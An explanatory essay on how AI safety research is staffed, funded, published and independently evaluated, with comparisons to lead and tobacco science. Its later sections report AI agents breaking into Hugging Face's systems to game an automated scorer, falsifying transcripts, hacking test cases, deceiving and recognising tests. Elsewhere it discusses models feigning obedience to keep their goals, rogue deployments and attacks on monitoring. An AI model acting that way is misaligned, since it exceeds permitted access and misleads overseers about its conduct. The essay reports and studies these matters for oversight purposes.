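In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to solve the alignment of superintelligent systems within four years. Leike explained the plan in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 24). The team would first build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, far more than a charity could have offered.

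By August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (systems that could match people at most tasks) had left, according to a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Leike was among them, but he stayed in the industry by moving to Anthropic.

### How many people, and who pays them

For a March 2026 column, which Mint carried as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the journalist Parmy Olson asked the leading AI developers how many people they employed on safety. They declined to say, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to estimate the number from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.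 Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

Glass.ai included temporary fellows and outsiders who report software flaws for a reward, and it treated computer security and protecting users' mental health as safety work. These choices raised its count, but it could find only people whose work was visible online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none supplied a better number. Anthropic added that its safety work was spread across all its key teams.

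A 2025 estimate based on a list of organisations gave a very different picture. It put the number of people working full time on technical AI safety at about 600 worldwide, a total repeated by the Longterm Wiki, a reference site. Only 85 of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The largest employer on the list was the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50. The compiler estimated the size of company teams partly from their published research plans, and one reader was surprised by how low the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were.

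On the 2025 figures, the companies employ about one in seven of the field's technical researchers. Using Glass.ai's count of 373 company researchers instead of 85 raises that to about two in five. The true share is uncertain, partly because there is no agreed definition of safety work. With either figure, the field is developer-embedded, meaning that the companies employ, fund or give access to many of the researchers who judge their products.

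Outside researchers can get money from sources other than industry, which lead researchers could not do before the 1960s. According to the same wiki, philanthropic funding for AI safety was $110–130 million a year in 2024, though the wiki takes that figure from someone else's overview. Governments also fund some of the work. So far, alignment looks more like smoking research, where scientists could turn to public funds, than like lead research.

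The division between academic and company researchers is not always clear, however. Dawn Song is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and the 2025 estimate listed her with other academics among the field's research groups. In July 2026 she signed a public statement as a vice president of AI research at Meta, so counting her only as an independent academic would overlook her job there.

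### What the companies publish

Delaney and colleagues collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a server where researchers post papers before peer review, and kept papers whose first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They found 80 papers and assigned each to one topic. Their scope was slightly broader than alignment because it included preventing misuse.

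| Topic | What the researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, including where people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's inner workings into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Prevent bad behaviour in unusual situations | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test whether a model has dangerous abilities | 9 |
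| Power-seeking tendencies | Find out whether models seek power, and stop them | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove a model's ability to do dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create small examples of deception and test remedies on them | 1 |
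| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 |

Five of every eight papers were on the top two topics. Human feedback was the largest topic, partly because it also improves the product. In the best-known method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Researchers developed this as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend customers.

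Delaney and colleagues therefore asked how much research on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation and make its product more useful. They identified three topics with few or no papers that companies would probably have little more reason to pursue later: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They thought progress on these might depend on governments, charities and universities.

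The forecast about model organisms has held up poorly, at least at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment stress-testing team, wrote in late 2025 that such experiments were "one of the best things we can do", partly because evidence of hard problems could persuade the rest of the world to invest in solving them. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the values of companies' staff out of their analysis, but those values seem to have mattered here. Hubinger's nine research priorities also include control, which had no papers in 2024, but not multi-agent safety or formal proofs.

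That is one researcher's list, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 count by topic. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* gives a later but cruder count. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, all up to 2025, and had an AI model judge from each title whether the post or paper concerned safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic.

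Readers found serious problems with this count. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website that Finke had not searched. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of general science, which lowers the share of its papers that are about safety. And developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so no count of publications can show how a company divides its effort. Suppose a company has 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects. If it publishes all of the safety projects and 10 of the capability projects, two-thirds of its papers will be about safety, although four-fifths of its work is on capability.

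Secrecy can affect safety papers too. Finke says safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind report having more trouble than others getting resources or permission to publish. His account is second-hand. A company can have good reasons to hold back a paper, such as keeping attackers from learning how its defences work, but readers cannot tell how many papers it stopped or what their conclusions were.

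### Models that do the research

Developers now use their own models for much of the work. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Leike wrote that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing almost all of his team's research code, which people had mostly written by hand a year earlier. Claude also did most of the transcript reading (transcripts are records of what a model did in a test) and audited other models. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep these tools.

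Leike recognises that models have poor judgement about which research is worth doing. He suggests asking them to try many things, picking out the interesting findings and having models replicate those many times. A reader objected in a comment on his post that people trust science because different groups make different mistakes and correct each other. Copies of one model, or closely related models, may share subtle errors that repetition would not expose.

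Kehoe's studies went wrong in this way because the same laboratory contamination affected all of them. With AI, a misaligned model could also deliberately sabotage the research. Hubinger wants researchers to make such sabotage as hard as possible, so that they can still get useful work from a model they don't fully trust. The three historical cases had no comparable danger, because the product could not take part in its own safety testing.

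### The comparison with tobacco

The most direct comparison of AI companies with cigarette companies concerns university professors. Abdalla and Abdalla started from four goals that tobacco companies pursued by funding universities: looking responsible, influencing universities' decisions, influencing which questions scientists study, and finding sympathetic academics. They then looked for signs that money from large technology companies could serve the same goals.

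Abdalla and Abdalla's main evidence is a count of computer science professors with industry funding at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 per cent) had received awards or grants directly from one of 14 technology companies. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, the figure was 19 of 33 (58 per cent). When they also counted student funding and past jobs, including internships, 32 of those 33 had some financial tie.

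They also found that ten of 17 opinion pieces on AI and society in the journals *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with a financial tie. Leaked documents showed that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research on some topics and required them to consult its policy and public relations staff. These controls resemble the lawyers' role in tobacco research more closely than any grant does.

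The percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The funding of 16 of the 49 ethics professors was unknown, so the share with direct grants could be as low as 39 per cent. Ethics professors were also no more likely to have direct grants than AI professors in general, 58 per cent of whom did. If companies were using grants to win over their critics in particular, one would expect a higher share among ethics professors. Computer scientists also often work for Google, Microsoft or IBM at some point, as Mohamed Abdalla did when he was an intern at Google, because those companies are major employers in their field, whereas a cancer researcher would rarely have been an intern at Philip Morris.

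Most importantly, Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the funded professors' conclusions with those of the others. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero made that comparison for reviews of passive smoking, which made their evidence strong. Abdalla and Abdalla show that funders have an opportunity to influence professors, and they argue that money can shift a researcher's views through long familiarity, without anyone planning it. They could be right, but their count of funded professors would be the same if they were wrong.

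They also studied a different group, academics who wrote about fairness and social effects, mostly before the current developers of large models became important. The companies did not pay most of those academics' salaries, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI do pay their alignment researchers, which is a much stronger tie and one that everybody can see.

### Researchers who leave and researchers who stay

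Alignment researchers who object to their employers' conduct have often resigned. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, left with a public letter saying that "the world is in peril". Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that he had found it hard to ensure that the organisation's principles guided its actions. In the same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its reported plans for advertising in ChatGPT, a business concern rather than an alignment one. Later in the year David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that the companies were not "being nearly careful enough".

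*The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, a blog post highly critical of OpenAI, describes Robinson's departure. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that week. Dismissals alone do not show that a company is punishing dissent, since employers also dismiss people for breaking rules. Robinson wrote that people needed to look beyond particular rules and laws to the companies' culture. The blogger agrees, and adds that no rule can stop people determined to get round it.

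Employees who stay at AI companies may speak less freely than those who leave. When Palisade Research published interviews about the risk of human extinction, most interviewees were former employees. The blog post *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* attributes this mainly to cultural pressure on current staff and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. Former employees can also face financial pressure to stay quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI asked its departing staff to promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned.

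However, dissenters in AI have an advantage that Clair Patterson lacked. Developers compete fiercely for a small number of skilled people, and a company with a reputation for recklessness may struggle to hire them. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin thinks the fear of losing staff is one reason why public criticism of developers has worked well for the effort put into it. Kehoe's colleagues had no rival laboratory they could threaten to join.

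### Companies that warn about their own product

The heads of AI companies say in public that their technology could be extremely dangerous, whereas the makers of leaded gasoline, cigarettes and opioids told the public that their products were safe or that nobody had proved them dangerous.

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement warning that AI progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Their reason was that the companies believe they are close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing that research, since no company or country wants to slow down alone.

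The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later more than 1,200. The signatories included Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as well as four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the idea (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Altman said on a podcast that pacing development might be necessary to give society time to adapt.

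A similar statement from a cigarette company's chief executive in 1954 would be hard to find. Frank statements from inside that industry, such as the chemist Alan Rodgman's description of the evidence against cigarettes as "overwhelming", stayed in company files until lawsuits made them public. Hubinger first wrote his warning as a memo to colleagues and published a version of it about a month later.

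The companies also publish failures of their own models. Leike wrote that Claude Sonnet 3.7 "loves hacking test cases" and that early versions of Opus 4 set a record for deception before his team fixed most of the problem. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, but OpenAI explained what its models had done. R. J. Reynolds, by contrast, left much of its data on cigarette smoke unpublished.

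These differences are real but limited. The signatories did not promise that their companies would slow down, and they did not all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes personal comments from some of them, including Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The roughly 1,200 signatories are also a small minority of the staff at these companies, four of which together employ more than 11,000 people.

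Publishing a failure also does not guarantee that a company will act on it. Robinson led the writing of the system card for Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. He then resigned because he thought the company's approach to safety was inadequate. Rodgman's memos could not influence regulators because nobody outside Reynolds saw them, but Robinson's reports were public and OpenAI still released the model.

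### How alarm can serve a company

A warning that a product might overpower humanity also implies that the product is extremely capable, which is useful to a company looking for investors. Delaney and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety probably helps a developer attract talent and customers. A company that asks for regulation may also hope to shape it.

The blogger who wrote about Robinson rejects this reading. If the companies were using fear as marketing, he argues, they would not discourage their own staff from talking about the danger, and the most worried employees would not feel they had to resign before speaking. This is a good argument that the alarm is sincere, but a company could sincerely believe in the danger and still prefer rules that suit it.

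In what may be an example, Wiblin says Anthropic quietly circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government halt the training of a dangerous model only through a single court in Washington. The Commerce Secretary would have to sign off on a detailed case, establish an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would owe the regulator no deference. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would then have to prove its case again. The bill would also stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents.

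Strict conditions have some justification, because an official who could easily stop a company's work might abuse that power, and the White House would keep other tools, such as export controls. But the draft, as Wiblin describes it, would require people who think a model is dangerous to prove it before any harm had occurred. A company can therefore warn loudly about a technology and still support a version of the Kehoe rule for its own product.

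The warnings also mainly concern future systems. The companies are much more reassuring about the models they sell now, perhaps rightly. The most commercially important claim would be that the next, far more powerful model is aligned well enough to release, and no company would have reason to make that claim until the model existed. Ethyl's history shows that early caution does not guarantee later caution. In 1925 the makers of leaded gasoline voluntarily stopped selling it while the Surgeon General's experts investigated, and Kehoe spent the next four decades assuring people that it was safe.

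Delaney and colleagues suspect that developers may become more driven by profit as the financial stakes grow. If so, a company's openness today is weaker evidence of what it will say when a release is worth much more.

### Leike and Hubinger

The clearest current disagreement over how hard alignment will be is between two Anthropic employees. One of them, Leike, was worried enough in early 2025 by the deception and cheating he saw in new models to write an internal memo. By January 2026 he thought the memo had been wrong. Anthropic's audits showed large improvements over six months, and simple changes to the training data had nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, in which a model given a task acts against the people it works for.

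Leike thinks his team only has to build a model that is as good as the team at alignment research and that the team trusts to do the work. That model could then work on aligning a superintelligence, which he accepts is an unsolved problem. People could still read and check the model's work, because alignment research is their own field.

Hubinger agrees that current models are mostly well aligned and that automating the research is a good plan. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he argues that the evidence so far comes from the easy part of the problem. Researchers have caught models misbehaving because the models were bad at hiding it, often writing out their bad intentions. A more capable model might hide its intentions better. He also thinks people may have to solve some of the hard problems before they can trust the automated researcher, and that a race between companies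 could leave too little time to do all the work at the end.

Hubinger worries most about a kind of training that developers have barely started. A model trained to run a business for months, and rewarded for profit, could learn to gather resources and influence, and to appear obedient so that nobody would change its goals. In early 2024 he put the chance that such training would lead to catastrophe at 20 to 25 per cent. Companies have a strong reason to try it, because a model that could run a business would be worth a lot.

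Leike and Hubinger therefore disagree more about the order of events than about the present. Leike expects to have a trustworthy automated researcher before the hard problems arrive, while Hubinger thinks the hard problems may come first. Experiments on current models cannot settle this, but Hubinger hopes that model organisms, which are models with deliberately built-in faults, can provide an early look at those problems.

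Neither man seems to hold his view because of his employer. Leike was already optimistic in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI and told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that his approach was "pretty likely going to work". People outside the companies are divided too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an independent organisation, told Transformer that methods for overseeing stronger models had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe systems are possible but that companies will not build them without regulation.

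However, sincere disagreement does not rule out industrial selection. Joel Morganroth believed in his way of testing heart drugs before any company paid him, and the companies' money made his view the standard one. Anthropic currently employs both Leike and Hubinger and lets both publish. It could come to rely on the optimist without silencing the pessimist by giving the optimist's team more staff and computing power. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because developers do not publish how they allocate these.

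## Who holds the evidence on whether AI systems are safe

Anyone with an account can test a released AI model. Academics and journalists use the same chatbots as customers and publish what goes wrong. AI developers therefore have nothing like the monopoly on data about released models that Robert Kehoe's laboratory had on data about lead.

Developers control access to everything else. They use new models internally, often long before releasing them, and they never release some of them. Outsiders need the developer's permission to study those models, their training and the records of what they did inside the company. If the worst failures happen during internal use, developers have a monopoly on the most important evidence.

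### What outside testers receive

For several years outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. In 2024 the US and British governments' AI safety institutes ran their first joint test, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under voluntary agreements with the company. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90 per cent of the hacking tasks meant for non-experts and 36 per cent of those meant for apprentices. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked, and the institutes published this finding.

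OpenAI has made similar arrangements. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, it writes that since GPT-4 it has given outside teams early checkpoints, or saved copies of a model still in development, and that the teams apply their own methods. For its 2025 model o3, the testers included METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced models, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says it reports outsiders' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

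Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a nearly finished model misses too much. A model could do harm inside the company before anyone tests it for release, and it may recognise when it is being tested. The danger can also depend on how well the company monitors its models, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Outsiders who saw only release candidates would not have tested it.

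In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether the companies' agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, could start a "rogue deployment" and keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

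The companies could not veto this report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw without the public knowing, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its private information. Four companies appear in the report, and readers cannot tell whether others withdrew. The companies could also remove private details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

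METR says it accepted such terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected its judgement. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR published its terms, so readers can at least take them into account. Readers of the Bureau of Mines report in 1924 had no comparable warning that Ethyl could approve the text.

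METR depends on AI companies for access rather than money. According to its *Featured Research* page, it takes no payment for risk assessments, although companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Access may be harder to replace than a donor's money, since only OpenAI can provide OpenAI's unreleased models. One reader commented on the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

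Developers can reasonably reply that they cannot publish everything. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious people and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Publishing Kehoe's measurements of lead in urine would not have helped malicious people. Secrecy is therefore more defensible in AI, but outsiders still need a way to check what developers withhold.

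### The outside report on the Hugging Face incident

After the incident, OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research work at its offices for a total of six days and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment. Their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own.

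OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 joined the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass them on tasks they could not do, with stealing the answers a secondary aim.

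An outsider could not have learned any of this from a released model. But OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They did not examine earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove any private information from their report except a general description of the terms. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

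They could therefore establish much of what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI's remedies would prevent it from happening again. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address it. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

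When *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that OpenAI had imposed extremely restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that American air crash investigators have, and thought the law might have to require this after serious incidents. The investigators themselves called the exercise an excellent precedent and thanked OpenAI's staff for answering questions during an unusually busy time. Both views can be right, because a company can be generous by the standards of a voluntary system and still control which questions are investigated.

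### What came of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November. The terms vary greatly.

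| Evaluator and company | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff have roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. METR publishes without approval, and can publicly dispute the narrow redactions Anthropic may require |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Narrow access, and Anthropic must approve publication |
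| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, with access to agreed models and periods. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which rewards shape a model's behaviour | Access to material from that run. METR sets its own priorities within it |
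| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the pledge. METR's staff have office space and company hardware, and according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague. They can't access customer data, model architecture or legally privileged material. Companies normally withhold privileged material, but cigarette makers once used legal privilege to hide scientific reports by routing them through lawyers. METR's evaluators would have to notice if safety work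 began to move into Anthropic's legal department.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Regulators choose bank examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts have raised this concern about both Anthropic and OpenAI. It adds that each company had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, until Anthropic became more open during the talks. METR therefore had to negotiate its freedom to publish, and an evaluator with less standing might not have won it.

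The limits are tighter at OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and that OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo treats this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. It lets readers distinguish a reassuring finding from a question that Apollo could not pursue.

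In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The engagements are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed agree with him. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

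The three former employees knew the subject well because they had been closely involved in the outside report on Hugging Face, though they may also have a grievance. According to the blogger, OpenAI said it dismissed them over inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

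In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI describes these agreements as a beginning and says it intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work supports its commitments under the White House accord. Anthropic also cites the accord, so signatories can apparently offer very different amounts of access.

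Lawsuits may also produce evidence. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations, but the case could bring out internal documents, as the lawsuits against cigarette makers did.

### Thresholds that developers write

Access to a model is of limited use without a standard for judging its safety, and developers write their own standards. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets levels of dangerous capability and requires stronger safeguards at each. Anthropic commits not to release a model it finds too risky until those safeguards are in place. The company defines the levels, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has reached one.

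Some of the thresholds are hard to measure. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes a 2025 revision under which Anthropic would add protections if a model could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons. It would respond similarly to a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Two competent people could disagree about whether a model had reached either threshold, whereas Kehoe's limit for lead in blood was a number.

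The company can also revise the policy. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its scale by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections because it could not rule out that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not publicly defined the fourth level as promised.

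Anthropic answered that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 text, and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which were still missing. If the change came in October 2024, about seven months before the release, Anthropic probably did not rewrite the rule at the last minute to let this model through. But the main list of changes on Anthropic's website did not mention the dropped promise, and readers had to find it in a linked document that marked the edits.

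Revising a threshold is often right. American health officials repeatedly lowered the level of concern for lead in children's blood as evidence of harm accumulated. Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy before anyone had much experience with such rules, and it would be expected to have learned something since. But the health officials were not selling lead. When a company relaxes a rule for its own product, outsiders need to know whether new evidence or commercial pressure prompted the change, and they usually have only the company's explanation.

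Outsiders have begun to check some of these judgements. METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, including the one for Claude Opus 4.6. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In May 2026 METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that makes its argument about the catastrophic risk of models that automate research. METR then updated its review because it expected Anthropic to revise the section.

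For these reviews METR saw more than the public did. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages missing from an earlier public report, a draft of Anthropic's own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This is considerably better than ordinary peer review, but the review still starts from the case the company chose to make. A reviewer can find a weak step in that case but may not think to ask about a danger that nobody at the company tested for.

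### Models that recognise a test

Many safety evaluations put a model in a made-up situation and record what it does. The result is useful only if the model would do the same in a real situation. Apollo and OpenAI found in joint work that a model's awareness of being tested or watched affects its behaviour. They also found that as reinforcement learning proceeds, models can increasingly favour what they think the grader wants over what users ask for.

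As an invented example, suppose an evaluator puts a model through 1,000 test situations. The model recognises 600 of them as tests and behaves well in all 600. In the other 400 it misbehaves 40 times. The evaluator reports a misbehaviour rate of 4 per cent, but in real use, where there is no test to recognise, the rate would be 10 per cent. Running 10,000 tests would narrow the margin of error around 4 per cent but would not move the estimate towards 10 per cent.

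Suppose the next model behaves no better but recognises 900 of the 1,000 tests. It misbehaves in 10 of the remaining 100, so the evaluator reports a rate of 1 per cent. The developer would see a fall from 4 per cent to 1 per cent and could announce in good faith that the new model was much safer.

As with Kehoe's contaminated comparison groups, the error makes the hazard look smaller, and collecting more data doesn't remove it. But Kehoe compared exposed workers with people who also carried lead, whereas an evaluator in this example measures the model itself wrongly. The contamination in Kehoe's laboratory also did not depend on how dangerous lead was, while a more capable model may be better at recognising tests, so the error could grow along with the potential harm.

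Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer, however. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and behaved badly to pass it. A developer that saw only this behaviour might overestimate the danger in ordinary use. Both the size and the direction of the error are therefore uncertain.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by studying behaviour outside tests. Apollo will examine whether models have tried to subvert their safeguards during OpenAI's ordinary internal use. Anthropic's researchers have looked inside models for signs that good behaviour depends on recognising a test, and Goodfire specialises in the same kind of analysis. All of this requires access to models or records that only the developer can give, whereas Patterson could build his own clean laboratory.

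Those records may not be accurate either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The falsifications were small and aimed at an automated scorer, not at people. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, so the investigators could still read what they intended. This method would fail if future models stopped writing their intentions down. For that reason, one of Apollo's four questions is whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion.

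### Whether to wait for evidence

In AI policy, the argument over the burden of proof has mostly been about whether governments should regulate before serious harm has occurred.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect the views of people who would wait for more evidence before regulating AI. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, he wrote that rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk from future AI that matches human abilities, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. Martin Casado, an investor, wants new rules only once people understand how much danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. In 2024, 17 researchers wrote that policies requiring a heavy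 commitment from government should meet a high standard of evidence.

These are serious reasons. A law written for an imagined danger may miss the real one and keep useful products from people who need them. Doctors who withheld opioids from dying patients for fear of addiction also caused suffering.

Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is skewed, so waiting for more of it will systematically neglect some dangers. One reason is that companies disclose selectively. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed it without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. And a system can run well for a long time before it fails. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before its tenth launch failed.

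Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reports of incidents.

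By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine of the 15 in full and five in part, including requirements for internal risk assessments and incident reports. Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute for AI. None of the seven governments they studied fully required independent risk assessments. The agreements with METR and Apollo came from the companies' own promises.

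Part of the argument depends on a comparison with tobacco. Casper and colleagues print three quotations that call for more evidence, one each about smoking, climate change and AI, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is striking, but the same words could sensibly have been written about a drug that turned out to be harmless. They also report that five of the 17 researchers had for-profit affiliations that the article did not disclose, including a vice president at Meta. That was a failure, because policy makers would have wanted to know, but it doesn't refute what the 17 wrote.

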